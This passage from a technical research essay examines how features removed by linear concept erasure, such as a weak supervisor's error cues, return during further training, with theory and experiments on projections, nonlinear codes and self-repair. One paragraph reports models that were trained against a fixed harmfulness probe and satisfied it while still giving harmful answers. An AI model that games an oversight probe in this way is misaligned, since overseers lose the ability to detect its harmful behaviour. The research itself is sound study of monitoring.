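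The frozen encoding has a less obvious consequence. Suppose training continues until the student has fully regained its reliance through the new direction, and someone then takes the projection out. The head would read the old encoding as well as the new one, and each contributes $\beta_u$. The student would overrate long essays twice as much as its supervisor does. (Weight decay, which shrinks weights throughout training, would reduce this effect.)

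LEACE is not usually an orthogonal projection, so the new encoding grows along $P^\top w$ instead of $Pw$. It still has no component in the directions that $P$ sends to zero. In the earlier two-dimensional example, $P^\top w$ points along the first coordinate, where the supervisor's error reappeared after a few hypothetical training steps.

### A one-time weight edit regrows at least as fast

Fel and colleagues do not analyze a one-time weight edit, but one can extend their calculation to it. Replace $W$ with $PW$ once, leave the head alone, and continue training without a projection. The student's mark is again $w^\top W x$, so the $P$ in front of each gradient disappears and

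$$\dot{W}_u = \beta_u\, w, \qquad \Delta\hat\beta_u = \eta\,\lVert w\rVert^2\beta_u$$

for the first step. The squared length of the head splits into two parts:

$$\lVert w\rVert^2 = \lVert Pw\rVert^2 + \lVert A^\top w\rVert^2$$

The second part is the head's existing weights on the erased directions. The edit removed the feature from those directions but left these weights in place, so the feature can return there as well as along the new direction.

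With one core feature and $\beta_c = \beta_u = 1$, the encoder can represent quality as (1, 0) and length as (0, 1), and the head is (1, 1). The initial rate is 1 under the fixed projection and 2 after the weight edit. One step of size 0.1 gives the following.

| Erasure | Surviving length column after one step | Reliance restored |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed projection | (0.1, 0) | 10% |
| Weight edit, head unedited | (0.1, 0.1) | 20% |
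| Weight edit, head edited too | (0.1, 0) | 10% |

The last row replaces both $w$ with $Pw$ and $W$ with $PW$. Each weight's gradient along the erased direction is then a multiple of other weights that are zero, so the old route stays closed and the student learns exactly as it would under a fixed projection. This requires both $w$ and $W$ to be zero along that direction. In a deep network, many later matrices may read the erased direction, and an edit that misses some of them leaves the old route partly open.

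The factor of 2 comes from the equal coefficients. If the head trained from zero on an encoder with orthonormal columns, the error feature regrows faster after the weight edit than under the fixed projection by a factor of $1 + \beta_u^2/\lVert\beta_c\rVert^2$. With $\beta_u = 0.5$ and $\lVert\beta_c\rVert = 1$, the factor is only 1.25. The fixed projection therefore delays the return most when the student relied heavily on the error feature, but even then it does not prevent the return.

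Experiments provide some evidence about the route that recovery takes after a weight edit. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, trained small two-layer networks to recognize logical clauses, which are groups of inputs that must all be on. To erase a clause, they fine-tuned a network to strengthen that clause, then subtracted the resulting weight change from the original network's weights. Fine-tuning the edited network on all the clauses brought the erased one back in a median of 10 epochs (passes through the data).

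They then compared each neuron's weight change during fine-tuning with its change during erasure. For erased clauses, on average at least 97% of the size of the later change lay along the line of the earlier one. The measure doesn't distinguish moving back along that line from moving further away, but the clauses recovered, which suggests the weights mostly moved back. The linear model predicts this pattern because the edit and the first training step both change only the weights that read $u$.

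### The early-stopping window

So far, length has been unrelated to quality. In practice, a supervisor-error feature often correlates with things the student should use. For example, longer essays may contain more arguments. Fel and colleagues write

$$u = \rho\, d^\top x_c + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\varepsilon$$

where $d$ is a unit vector that picks out one combination of core features, $\rho$ is its correlation with $u$, and $\varepsilon$ is independent noise. After the erasure, the student can lower its loss by rebuilding length or by giving more weight to $d^\top x_c$, which can partly stand in for length. It does both at first. Later it shifts the weight back to length, because length predicts the supervisor's error better.

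The student's coefficients follow

$$\dot{\hat\beta} = -M\,\Sigma\,(\hat\beta - \beta), \qquad M = \lVert Pw\rVert^2 I + (PW)^\top(PW)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. $M$ changes as the weights change, which makes the equation hard to solve, so Fel and colleagues replace it with a constant multiple of the identity, $\mu I$. This is equivalent to training the encoder with a fixed head. The error then splits into a part that decays at the fast rate $\mu(1+\rho)$ and a part that decays at the slow rate $\mu(1-\rho)$. The share of reliance that has returned by time $t$ is

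$$\frac{\hat\beta_u(t)}{\beta_u} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(e^{-\mu(1+\rho)t} + e^{-\mu(1-\rho)t}\right)$$

Meanwhile the extra weight on $d^\top x_c$ rises to a peak and falls back to zero. The peak is at

$$t_{\text{stop}} = \frac{1}{2\mu\rho}\ln\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$$

which is where Fel and colleagues suggest stopping. For $\rho = 0.9$ and $\mu = 1$, the fast rate is 1.9, the slow rate is 0.1, and the stopping time is about 1.64. By then, about 55% of the reliance has returned, and only about 4% of the loss that the erasure added remains. If length and quality were uncorrelated, the student would have to regain 81% of its reliance to reach the same loss. The slow phase is also quite forgiving, since 95% of the reliance isn't back until about $t = 23$. If training continues to convergence, however, all of it returns.

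This is useful for training a model that fits its labels while relying less on one feature. It is much less useful for keeping a student from copying its supervisor's errors, because a student that fits the weak labels almost perfectly must reproduce nearly all of those errors, whichever feature it uses. The last column shows the student's mean squared error against the true marks, calculated from the same formulas, as a share of the supervisor's mean squared error.

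| Correlation $\rho$ | Stopping time ($\mu = 1$) | Reliance returned | Added loss remaining | Supervisor's error copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 62% | 11% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 1.64 | 55% | 4% | 87% |
| 0.95 | 1.93 | 53% | 2% | 93% |

At $\rho = 0.9$, the student has an extra weight of 0.402 on the stand-in and 0.553 on length, in units of $\beta_u$, and the two largely reinforce each other. If the student later marked essays in which length no longer correlated with quality, the copied share would fall to 47%, so stopping early gives some protection against a change in the data. But on data like the training set, the student's marks are best right after the erasure, before it trains on any more weak labels.

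The prospects are worse still for yes/no labels. Consider an example in which the truth $y$ and the weak label $\tilde{y}$ are each $+1$ or $-1$, the two true answers are equally common, and 20% of the labels in each class are wrong. The signed error $\tilde{y} - y$ is zero where the supervisor is right, and its correlation with the truth is about $-0.45$. The core feature that stands in for the error is then the truth, with a negative weight. Without the error feature, the best linear prediction of the weak label is $0.6y$, the same harmless rescaling as with a frozen encoder. However, the error feature is returning at the same time. With $\mu = 1$, the student's answer on every mislabeled item flips to the weak label at about $t = 0.60$, when 43% of the student's reliance on the error feature has returned. The formula gives a stopping time of 1.08, after the student has copied all the errors.

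These results also differ from the early-stopping results for ordinary weak-to-strong training. In the theorem by Oh and colleagues, the student starts with no knowledge of the task, and the bound on its stopping time increases when the easy signals are weaker or rarer. Stopping early helps because the student learns the truth before the errors. A well-trained student already fits the truth when its error feature is erased, so it can lower its loss only by relearning the errors. The early-stopping window in ordinary training is therefore poor evidence of a similar window after an erasure.

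The constant $M$ is a rather strong simplification. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) argues that fixing the head is less realistic than assuming the head stays at its best setting while the encoder learns. Fel and colleagues describe their choice as essentially the worst case for early stopping, because the true $M$ initially favors the core features. In the example with unit coefficients, its initial values are 2 for the core features and 1 for length. If $M$ is held at those values instead, the extra weight on the stand-in peaks when 40% of the reliance has returned and 7% of the added loss remains. The student still copies 84% of the supervisor's error, so the conclusion about errors doesn't depend much on the choice of $M$.

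### Residual networks

Most large models, including transformers, are residual networks. A running list of activations, called the residual stream, passes through a series of blocks, each of which reads the stream and adds its output to it:

$$r^i = r^{i-1} + f_i(r^{i-1})$$

Suppose the projection comes after block $j$. Since a block's output simply joins the stream, the gradient that passes down through the projection reaches every block below without having to pass through the blocks in between. Fel and colleagues call this the direct path. If block $i$ ends by multiplying some internal activations $g_i$ by a matrix $W_{\text{out}}^i$, the direct path contributes

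$$-(Pw)\,\mathbb{E}[\delta\, g_i]^\top$$

to the rate of change of that matrix, where $w$ now stands for a linear approximation of everything above the projection. This is the earlier formula with $g_i$ in place of $x$. Just after an exact erasure, $\mathbb{E}[\delta g_i]$ is approximately $-\beta_u$ times the covariance between $g_i$ and the erased feature. Every such matrix whose inputs carry a linear trace of length therefore receives a push to write length into the direction that the upper layers already read.

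These pushes add up. By the same reasoning as before, the first step along the direct path restores about

$$\eta\,\lVert Pw\rVert^2\beta_u \sum_{i=0}^{j} \lVert \operatorname{Cov}(g_i, u)\rVert^2$$

where $i = 0$ is the layer that turns inputs into activations. If ten blocks carried the feature as strongly as that first layer does, the first step would restore eleven times as much as in the two-layer model. This sum is an extrapolation from Fel and colleagues' result and ignores interactions between blocks, but it suggests that depth below the projection speeds up the return.

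The claim that the old encoding is frozen is also weaker in a deep network. Only the final output matrix of the last block before the projection keeps its component along the erased directions. An earlier block can keep writing length into those directions if a later block moves it out before the projection. The blocks above the projection read projected activations but add their outputs to the full stream, so they can write into the erased directions again. In a transformer, attention can also bring the feature in from another word in the text. The derivation assumes that block outputs are added directly to the stream, which excludes designs that normalize the stream after each addition.

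The theory allows some blocks to change more than others. Fel and colleagues trained a language model with a penalty on its reliance on sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), and most of the weight changes were in the few layers just below the penalized one. A penalty differs from a projection that erases a feature, so their result is only a rough guide to where an erased feature would return.

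### How much depends on the assumptions

Theories of learning often start with linear networks. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) explains that such a network computes a linear function of its input, but its weights still follow nonlinear dynamics during training. The simplification leaves out any feature that the network has to compute from a nonlinear combination of its inputs, which is a serious omission for supervisor errors.

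A supervisor that overrates long essays adds to their marks. A supervisor that gets long yes/no questions wrong makes a different kind of error, because length pushes the label towards "no" when the truth is "yes" and towards "yes" when the truth is "no". If both answers are equally common among long questions, length doesn't correlate with the weak label, so its coefficient $\beta_u$ is zero and the linear model predicts that length won't return. A student could still use length by combining it with the true answer. If layers below the erasure already compute that combination, the theory applies to the combination. Otherwise, the network has to learn it first, which may take much longer. Nonlinear layers also allow the feature to return as a nonlinear code.

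Kodama and colleagues found a case where recovery was much slower than the linear model would suggest. They trained fresh networks to imitate the original on every clause except the erased one. None of these networks recovered the clause within 60 epochs of training on the full dataset, although they did when trained on that clause alone. The researchers suggest that the new networks' encoding of the other clauses left little room for another. A clause is a nonlinear combination of inputs, so the head's existing route to other features probably helped little. These were tiny networks trained on logical formulas, but the result shows that an erased feature does not always return immediately, even when the labels reward it.

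The assumption of squared loss matters less. With logistic loss, which is usual for yes/no labels, and normally distributed inputs, the initial rate is multiplied by the average slope of the logistic function, which is at most a quarter. In the example with unit coefficients, the average slope is about 0.18, so the feature still starts to return at the first step, but about five times more slowly. It returns more slowly still if the student's original predictions were confident. The optimizer can also change the speed. Adam, a standard optimizer for language models, rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size, so a small gradient does not necessarily produce a small step.

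An inexact erasure leaves some of the feature in the surviving directions. Fel and colleagues find that the feature then regrows from a higher starting point but at nearly the same speed. A better estimate of the erased directions would therefore lower the starting point without making the erasure last much longer.

The model also assumes that the student relied on the feature before the erasure, but the result for the fixed projection does not need this assumption. The rate depends on which features help fit the labels and on how the head weights the core features, so a student that had not yet learned to use the error feature would start using it at the same rate. Previous reliance does matter for a weight edit. If the head never used the erased directions, then $A^\top w = 0$, and the feature regrows no faster after a weight edit than under the fixed projection.

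Whether the head has learned anything matters much more. If the head were set to zero at erasure, $Pw$ would be zero and the encoder would initially receive no gradient. The head would first have to learn to read the core features. In the example with unit coefficients, reliance on length would grow as roughly $t^3/2$, reaching 0.05% at $t = 0.1$ instead of about 10%. *How are linear representations learned?* reports a similar delay in networks with nothing erased, where a head that starts at zero spends the early steps learning a useful map from features to targets. The delay is short, and by the time the head is good at the task, the gradient passing through it can rebuild the error feature.

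Resetting the head also has a drawback. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) shows that training an encoder together with a random or zero head can distort good pretrained features, because the encoder's updates depend on the head's. It recommends training the head on the frozen encoder first. For an erased student, this would protect the features that represent the truth, but the trained head would also let the encoder start relearning the supervisor's errors as soon as it is unfrozen.

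## Experiments comparing a fixed projection with a refreshed one

The linear theory predicts that an erased feature will return along a new direction, where a newly fitted linear probe can detect it. Fel and colleagues tried refitting the eraser each time in a small residual network. The feature still came back, but in a form that linear probes could barely detect.

### The residual-network experiment

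Each input has six core features and one unwanted feature, all independent and normally distributed. The probability of a "yes" label depends on a weighted sum of the seven, in which the unwanted feature has a weight of 2. If we read this as weak supervision, the labels are the weak labels and the unwanted feature predicts the supervisor's errors. Accuracy then means agreement with the weak labels, so a high score is undesirable. Because the labels are partly random, the best possible accuracy is 0.792 even with the unwanted feature, and it is 0.608 without it.

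The network turns each input into 32 activations. It has one nonlinear block before the erasure and another after it, followed by a linear head. The blocks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Fel and colleagues trained the network for 10,000 steps, inserted a projection, and trained all the weights for another 6,000 steps. The projection removed the direction along which the activations covaried with the unwanted feature. They kept the projection fixed in one version and recomputed it every 20 steps in the other, running each version with five random seeds.

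They took three main measurements on new data. One was the $R^2$ of a linear probe, the share of the feature's variance that the probe predicts. Another was the accuracy just after a fresh erasure, for which they fitted a new projection to the current network and tested it without further training. They also measured the size of the nonlinear code, relative to the activations as a whole. Late in training, the two versions looked like this:

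| Measurement | Fixed projection | Refreshed every 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, $R^2$ | 1.00 | 0.12–0.27 |
| Accuracy just after a fresh erasure | 0.57–0.60 | 0.788–0.790 |
| Relative size of the nonlinear code | 5–6% | 27–29% |

Under the fixed projection, the network re-encoded the feature, as the theory predicts. The linear probe reached an $R^2$ of 1.00 by step 100, and the network returned to the best possible accuracy. A fresh erasure removed the feature again but did more damage than the original one. In the first 1,000 steps, it cut accuracy to between 0.42 and 0.56, below what a model can achieve without the feature.

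The refreshed version began in much the same way. For about 500 steps, the network re-encoded the feature linearly between refreshes, and the linear probe's $R^2$ averaged 0.89 to 0.98 just before each one. Each refresh removed the new encoding, and accuracy fell back to roughly 0.60 to 0.62. By step 600 to 800 in every run, however, another refresh reduced accuracy by less than 0.01. The linear probe now detected little, but a nonlinear probe recovered the feature with an $R^2$ of 0.95 to 0.96. The network was using the feature as much as it had before the first erasure.

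This is the possibility that *LEACE* left open in 2023, and here it took at most 800 steps.

### How a nonlinear code works

A ReLU unit that reads two quantities together also computes something close to their product. Let $a$ be a core feature and $b$ the unwanted one. Fel and colleagues split the unit's output into four parts:

$$\text{ReLU}(a+b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(a + \max(|a|,|b|) + b + \frac{ab}{\max(|a|,|b|)}\right)$$

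A linear eraser removes the $b$ on its own but leaves the last term, which still depends on $b$.

Suppose $a$ and $b$ are each +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability. The activations contain $a$, $b$ and the unit's output $h = \text{ReLU}(a+b)$. Projecting out the direction that covaries with $b$ leaves $a$ and, up to scale, $c = h - b/2$.

| Core feature $a$ | Unwanted feature $b$ | Unit's output $h$ | After erasure, $c$ |
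|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The average of $c$ is 0.5 when $b$ is +1 and also 0.5 when $b$ is −1. The average of $a$ is zero in both cases. No weighted sum of $a$ and $c$ can therefore separate the two groups on average, so the activations pass the test for linear guardedness. But $c$ is exactly 0.5 whenever $b$ is −1 and a full unit away from 0.5 whenever $b$ is +1. Hence

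$$b = |2c - 1| - 1$$

and since $|u| = \text{ReLU}(u) + \text{ReLU}(-u)$, two ReLU units in the next layer can recover the feature perfectly.

The network in the experiment has no constant terms, so its code differs slightly. The code is roughly the unwanted feature times a weighted sum of the core features, divided by the length of the whole input vector. This formula accounts for 92–94% of the code's variance. The code rises with the unwanted feature when the core sum is positive and falls when the sum is negative. These effects cancel, so a linear probe finds no net relationship. The upper block also receives the core features, so it can learn which sign applies.

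Refreshing does not create this code, since a nonlinear probe could already recover the feature just after the first erasure, with an $R^2$ of 0.90 to 0.93. The probe also worked on an untrained network that had gone through the same erasure (0.94 to 0.95), because random ReLU units produce such products by default. A nonlinear probe that succeeds after an erasure is therefore not evidence that the model relies on the feature. During training, the code grew to about three times its relative size and the upper block learned to read it.

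### Why it grows slowly

A linear encoding regrows along a direction the head already uses, so any regrowth lowers the loss immediately. A nonlinear encoding also needs a new decoder above it, and improving either one barely lowers the loss while the other is weak or missing.

Suppose the lower block writes the code with strength $p$ and the upper block reads it with strength $q$. The effect on the output is $pq$, so each strength's gradient is proportional to the other. If both start at 0.05 and the reward for using the feature stays constant, $pq$ takes about five times as long to reach 0.5 as a linear encoding that starts at zero and is read with strength 1.

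Under a fixed projection, the linear encoding forms first, and building another encoding would then do little to reduce the loss. The nonlinear code shrinks from 8–10% of the activations to 5–6%. Each refresh deletes the linear encoding but leaves the nonlinear code and its reader in place. It also raises the loss, so training again favors using the feature. The nonlinear code can therefore build up over many refreshes, even though it forms more slowly than the linear encoding, because it doesn't have to start over after each one.

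### Damage to the core features

Fel and colleagues repeated the experiment without the upper block, so that a linear head read the erased activations directly. When the projection was refreshed every 20 steps, accuracy fell to chance (0.50–0.51) after about 600 steps, well below the 0.608 available from the core features alone.

The linear head lost the unwanted feature because its output is a weighted sum of activations that no longer covary with that feature, so it can't use the nonlinear code. It also lost the core features. As in the linear theory, the unwanted feature regrows along the direction the head uses to read the core features, so each new projection removes some of both.

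The earlier example of essay marks roughly illustrates the size of this effect. Quality starts as (1, 0), length as (0, 1) and the head as (1, 1). Under a fixed projection, the linear equations end with quality at (0.84, 0), length at (0.84, 1) and the head at (1.19, 1). The second coordinate of length is its old encoding, which is still present before the projection is applied. A fresh projection would therefore have to remove the direction (0.84, 1), which is 40 degrees from the original. Removing it would reduce the student's response to a unit of quality from 1 to 0.17. The example exaggerates the overlap because it has only two dimensions, but the same thing seems to have happened in the larger network.

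If training continues under a fixed projection, the two directions slowly separate again, which is why accuracy after a fresh erasure recovered from 0.42–0.56 to 0.57–0.60. Frequent refreshes prevent this recovery because each one happens while the directions still overlap heavily. This suggests that a second erasure soon after the first could remove some of a weak-to-strong student's information about the truth.

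### Accuracy after a fresh erasure as a test

A low score from a linear probe could mean that the feature is gone or that the model now encodes it nonlinearly. Fel and colleagues distinguish the two by measuring accuracy just after a fresh erasure. If accuracy drops to the best possible without the feature, the model was relying on a linear encoding. If it stays higher, the model is still using the feature in some other way. If it drops further, the erasure has also removed core information.

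For a weak-to-strong student, the equivalent score is agreement with new weak labels. In the example of a supervisor that errs on long questions, agreement was 80% for a student that knew only the truth and 92% for one that also used the error feature. If agreement stayed near 92% after a fresh erasure, that would indicate a nonlinear code for the error feature. The reference level is harder to determine in practice because no real student knows every true answer. Checking the student's answers on items the supervisor got wrong would help.

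The test also depends on erasing the right direction, which is not the direction of a linear probe. When Fel and colleagues projected out the probe's direction instead, accuracy stayed at 0.79, which a reader could mistake for evidence of a nonlinear code. *Refit the Probe* (2026) found the same problem in pretrained models, where a new probe could still recover the feature after every direction used by the original probe had been deleted. An unchanged score after such a deletion therefore doesn't show that the model doesn't need the feature, though researchers often treat it as evidence of this. The paper recommends fitting just one new probe after each deletion and interpreting the model's score only if that probe fails to recover the feature.

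### The choice of refresh period

Fel and colleagues also varied the refresh period, using a single seed. The best possible accuracy in these runs was 0.806 with the feature and 0.652 without it.

| Refresh period | Linear probe, $R^2$ | Accuracy just after a fresh erasure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps or fewer | at most 0.014 | 0.80 |
| 20 steps or more | 0.90–0.93 | about 0.50 |

The network switched to a nonlinear encoding when refreshes were frequent. Infrequent refreshes gave it time to rebuild a linear encoding between them, and each refresh also removed much of the core information. No refresh period in the sweep produced the desired result of about 0.65 accuracy after a fresh erasure with no sign of the feature.

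These results conflict with the five-seed experiment at a period of 20 steps. The sweep found a linear rebuild at that period, but all five seeds developed a nonlinear code. According to the paper's comparison of theory and experiment, the code turns nonlinear after about 600 steps at this period. The sweep's measurements were taken between steps 4,000 and 6,000, late enough to detect this change.

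The different baselines may explain why the two results differ. If the unwanted feature has a weight of 2 in both cases, the accuracies imply that the six core weights have a combined length of roughly 0.95 in the five-seed experiment and 1.4 in the sweep. A head that gives more weight to the core features rebuilds the unwanted one faster. By the linear theory, the rebuild would be about twice as fast in the sweep, so a linear encoding would be more likely to return within a 20-step gap. This is a guess from the published numbers, but it is consistent with a period of 20 being close to the boundary. The five-seed result should count for more at that period. Neither experiment supports a general rule such as "refresh every 10 steps", because the boundary also depends on the learning rate, which was 0.05 in the five-seed runs.

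Training time matters as much as the refresh period. For the first few hundred steps of the five-seed experiment, refreshing every 20 steps more or less worked. The network kept rebuilding the feature, but a new erasure brought accuracy back to about the level possible without the feature. Stopping training then and erasing once more would have left a model that made little use of the feature, but doing the same several hundred steps later would have had almost no effect.

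### Refreshing on Waterbirds

Waterbirds, a standard dataset for studying reliance on backgrounds, consists of photographs of landbirds and waterbirds pasted onto scenes of land or water. Fel and colleagues built a version with 2,066 training birds in which every landbird appears on land and every waterbird on water. The test set has 256 other birds, each shown on both backgrounds. The main score is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. The pretrained image model DINOv2 scored 51.6% after ordinary training.

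The researchers found the background direction by placing each of 64 birds on both backgrounds and averaging the difference in activations. They then trained the whole model with a penalty on its reliance on that direction. The refresh changed which direction was penalized. Unlike the experiments above, this one did not use a projection to remove anything from the activations.

Without a penalty, the background direction hardly moved during training. With a penalty on the original direction, the background direction moved away from it, as the theory predicts for a fixed constraint. The fixed penalty still raised worst-group accuracy. Recomputing the direction every 100 steps kept the penalty on the current encoding, and the final scores ranged from 93% to 97.7% depending on the form of the penalty.

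The researchers then compared refresh periods of 50, 500 and 5,000 steps, with ten seeds each and an encoder learning rate of $10^{-6}$. With a refresh every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first refresh and stayed there. With longer periods, the model's use of the background grew back between refreshes, and accuracy dropped more sharply, though temporarily, after each refresh. The increase from 85% to 95% happened within the same runs, so it doesn't measure the difference between refreshing and not refreshing. Each run lasted five refresh periods, which is 250 steps at the shortest setting and 25,000 at the longest. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether refreshing every 50 steps would keep working for 25,000 steps.

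Waterbirds is also an easier problem than supervisor errors. The bird alone predicts every training label, so a model that ignores the background can still reach the lowest possible loss. Once it does, rebuilding the background feature can't lower the loss further. A student trained on weak labels can't reach the lowest loss without predicting the supervisor's errors, so training keeps favoring the return of the erased features. The small residual network is closer to weak supervision in this respect, even though its data are artificial.

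Fel and colleagues also refreshed an actual projection on Waterbirds, refitting LEACE at the last layer after every training step in DINOv2 and in ResNet-50, an older image model. Below the eraser, the background direction increasingly overlapped with the direction that separates the two kinds of bird. The cosine between them rose from 0.04 to 0.39 in DINOv2 and from 0.14 to 0.44 in ResNet-50. Both models are much larger than the one in the first experiment, and the result supports the finding that repeated erasure puts core features at risk.

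Fel and colleagues also report that these runs produced no nonlinear code, because a nonlinear probe never did noticeably better than a linear one. But the probes read the activations before the eraser, where the linear probe was already nearly perfect, so this comparison could not have revealed a nonlinear code in the erased activations. Their main comparison of methods on DINOv2 provides better evidence, because its probes read the erased activations. At the last layer, both the original linear probe and a newly fitted nonlinear one failed. They attribute the absence of a nonlinear code to the linear readout above that layer, which could not use one. That matches the control experiment with a linear head, but they describe a three-layer nonlinear readout for the main comparison, so the explanation may not apply there. At a middle layer, however, LEACE left the background in a nonlinear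 form.

### Evidence from other systems

Several independent studies have tested parts of the comparison between a fixed and a refreshed projection on labels that reward the erased feature, but none appears to have repeated all of it.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) is the closest parallel in language models, though it used penalties instead of projections. The researchers trained models to lower the score of a probe for harmfulness or dishonesty. When the harmfulness probe stayed fixed, the training loss fell to zero, but the models still gave harmful answers. When they updated the probe after every training step, harmful answers became much rarer. In the dishonesty experiment, training against updated probes raised a model's honesty score from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75. This agrees with the Waterbirds result that a constraint works better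 if it is updated as the feature changes.

The models did not develop a nonlinear code, though. New linear probes detected harmfulness about as well after training as before, with an AUROC (the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful answer above a random harmless one) of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 in the original models. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) likewise found that retrained probes could still detect toxicity accurately. In Fel and colleagues' version of the harmfulness experiment, a nonlinear probe beat a linear one by only 0.02 to 0.04, about the same as in a model trained without a penalty.

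These results are evidence against the idea that frequent updating always leads to a nonlinear code. They are weaker evidence about weak-to-strong training. Nothing else in the harmfulness experiments rewarded harmful answers, so the models could satisfy the probe by changing their behavior. In weak-to-strong training, a student that did this would stop predicting its supervisor's errors, and its loss would rise.

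Eid and colleagues used a refreshed projection in training a model to recognize smiles without revealing gender. A nonlinear probe identified gender with 54.8% accuracy, below the 58.0% achievable by guessing from the smile label alone. But the probe's accuracy was also below that baseline, at 56.9%, when the same model was trained with no privacy mechanism, so training on smiles apparently did little to make the model encode gender. Eid and colleagues also trained against a nonlinear adversary, which would have suppressed a nonlinear encoding of gender. Their experiment shows that refreshing is compatible with good accuracy on the task, but it is a weak test of what happens when the erased feature helps predict the labels.

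A direction can also go out of date even when nothing is being erased. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fitted to a model fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training. A linear realignment of the activations, plus a constant shift, restored the probes in all nine cases, so the information was still there. On Waterbirds, by contrast, the background direction barely moved without a penalty. Ordinary drift evidently varies a lot between training runs, and it could make a fixed projection miss its target even if the labels didn't reward the feature.

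Erasing more than linear information might avoid the nonlinear code. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) tested this by erasing information about the class labels from image datasets and then training networks on the edited images. Linear erasure slowed learning in every architecture tested but did not always prevent it, which fits the finding that networks can use nonlinear information but take longer to learn it. Quadratic erasure also equalizes the variances and covariances of the classes, which would remove a product code like the one in the ReLU example. It usually slowed learning further in simple networks. In two modern architectures, however, the loss stayed high for about 16 epochs and then fell below the loss on unedited images.

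The eraser itself was the cause, because it applies a different transformation to each class and a flexible enough network can learn to recognize the transformations. An eraser like this for supervisor errors would transform correctly and incorrectly labeled items differently, so it could mark the errors it should hide. Quirke and Belrose also built a version that applies the same transformation to all items, but it leaves some of the quadratic information in place, and on some datasets networks learned faster with it than with linear erasure. Kernel-based erasers, another nonlinear approach, have a similar weakness. *LEACE* notes that an eraser fitted with one kernel tends not to work against others.

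## Erasing at one layer and at every layer

In all the cases so far, the eraser acted at a single layer. A large model does much of its computation above any such layer, and the layers there can rebuild what the eraser removed.

### How a feature returns above the eraser

The theory for residual networks implies that blocks above an eraser can write a feature back into the stream if they can compute it from information the eraser left behind. Attention can also bring the feature in from other tokens. For example, an eraser fitted at the token where the student gives its answer may not remove question length at other tokens, where the model can encode it along other directions. According to Fel and colleagues, permanently removing a set of directions would require projecting them out of the stream at every layer from the eraser upwards.

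Training pushes the upper blocks to rebuild the feature. In the linear theory, the gradient for a block below the eraser began with the projection $P$. The gradient for a block $i$ above the eraser never passes through the projection, so the same reasoning gives

$$-w\,\mathbb{E}[\delta\, g_i]^\top$$

where $g_i$ is the block's internal activations, $\delta$ is the difference between the student's output and the weak label, and $w$ approximates everything above the block. Without $P$, nothing keeps the update out of the erased directions. Its initial size depends on how strongly $g_i$ covaries with the erased feature. In a purely linear network that covariance would be zero, but ReLU units can turn a nonlinear code into activations that do covary with the feature. (This is an extension of Fel and colleagues' derivation, which covers the blocks below the eraser.)

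Their Waterbirds experiments clearly show an erased feature recovering in later layers. They applied LEACE at block 9 of DINOv2, in the middle of the network, while training all the weights. At that block, the original linear probe for the background had an AUROC of 0.44 and a newly fitted one had 0.59, both close to the 0.5 of random guessing. Nonlinear probes stayed above 0.98. Within two layers, linear probes could detect the background again.

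Fel and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear code. LEACE had given land and water scenes the same average activations, but they still varied in different directions, and the next layers converted that difference into a linear one. Attention may also have contributed if the image patches still carried the background. LEACE at block 9 did worse on the task itself than penalties on the model's reliance, which reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.9% to 93.8% at that block.

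Later layers can recover a feature without any training. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from one layer of BERT and fitted new probes to the layers above. When it was removed from any of the first seven layers, these probes scored only 5.7 to 12.7 percentage points below probes on the unedited model. Part of the recovery may be due to the erasure method, INLP, which repeatedly fits a linear probe and projects out its direction but can leave some linear information behind. The rest must come from computations that BERT already performs. A pretrained language model may therefore already have the kind of decoder for nonlinear codes that the small residual network had to learn.

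A probe's accuracy at detecting supervisor errors is a poor guide to where to put a single eraser. In every pretrained model that *Refit the Probe* tested, deleting the probe's direction did the most damage at a different layer from the one with the best probe. Belrose and colleagues found something similar when they erased part of speech from one BERT layer at a time. The model's predictions changed only mildly up to layer 8 and most at layer 11, although linear probes detected part of speech best in earlier layers.

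### Compensation without training

Interpretability researchers have noticed that when they delete one component of a language model, later components seem to make up for it. They call this self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found it between attention layers, even in models trained without dropout, which encourages redundancy by randomly deleting units during training. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traced some of it to neurons in the last layers. The effect was spread across many neurons. In one model, the thousand that changed most accounted for only about half of the total change in the final neuron layer.

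Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such components are not reacting to the deletion. They studied four chat models judging whether statements were true. In each model, one or two core neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. The researchers set the signal in these neurons to a chosen strength $\lambda$, where 1 is normal, 0 carries no information about the answer and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. Within that range, the contribution of a later component $r$ roughly followed a straight line:

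$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is what the component contributes independently of the core neurons, and $\gamma_r$ is its fixed response to them. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of those, which means they were already counteracting the core neurons before the erasure.

For example, suppose the core contributes 5 to the verdict and a counterweight contributes −1, for a total of 4. Deleting the core's signal removes both contributions, so the verdict falls by 4 instead of 5. The counterweight seems to have compensated for the deletion, although its weights and the way it responds to its input have not changed.

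This kind of compensation reduces an erasure's effect on the output without restoring the feature. The evidence for it comes from deleted neurons, but if it also happens when supervisor-error features are erased, it would take full effect in the first forward pass after the erasure. A study of regrowth should therefore measure the student after the erasure but before further training, and compare later results with that baseline.

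### Concept scrubbing

Belrose and colleagues also proposed a way to erase a concept at every layer, which they call concept scrubbing:

1. Compute the activations that enter the first layer.
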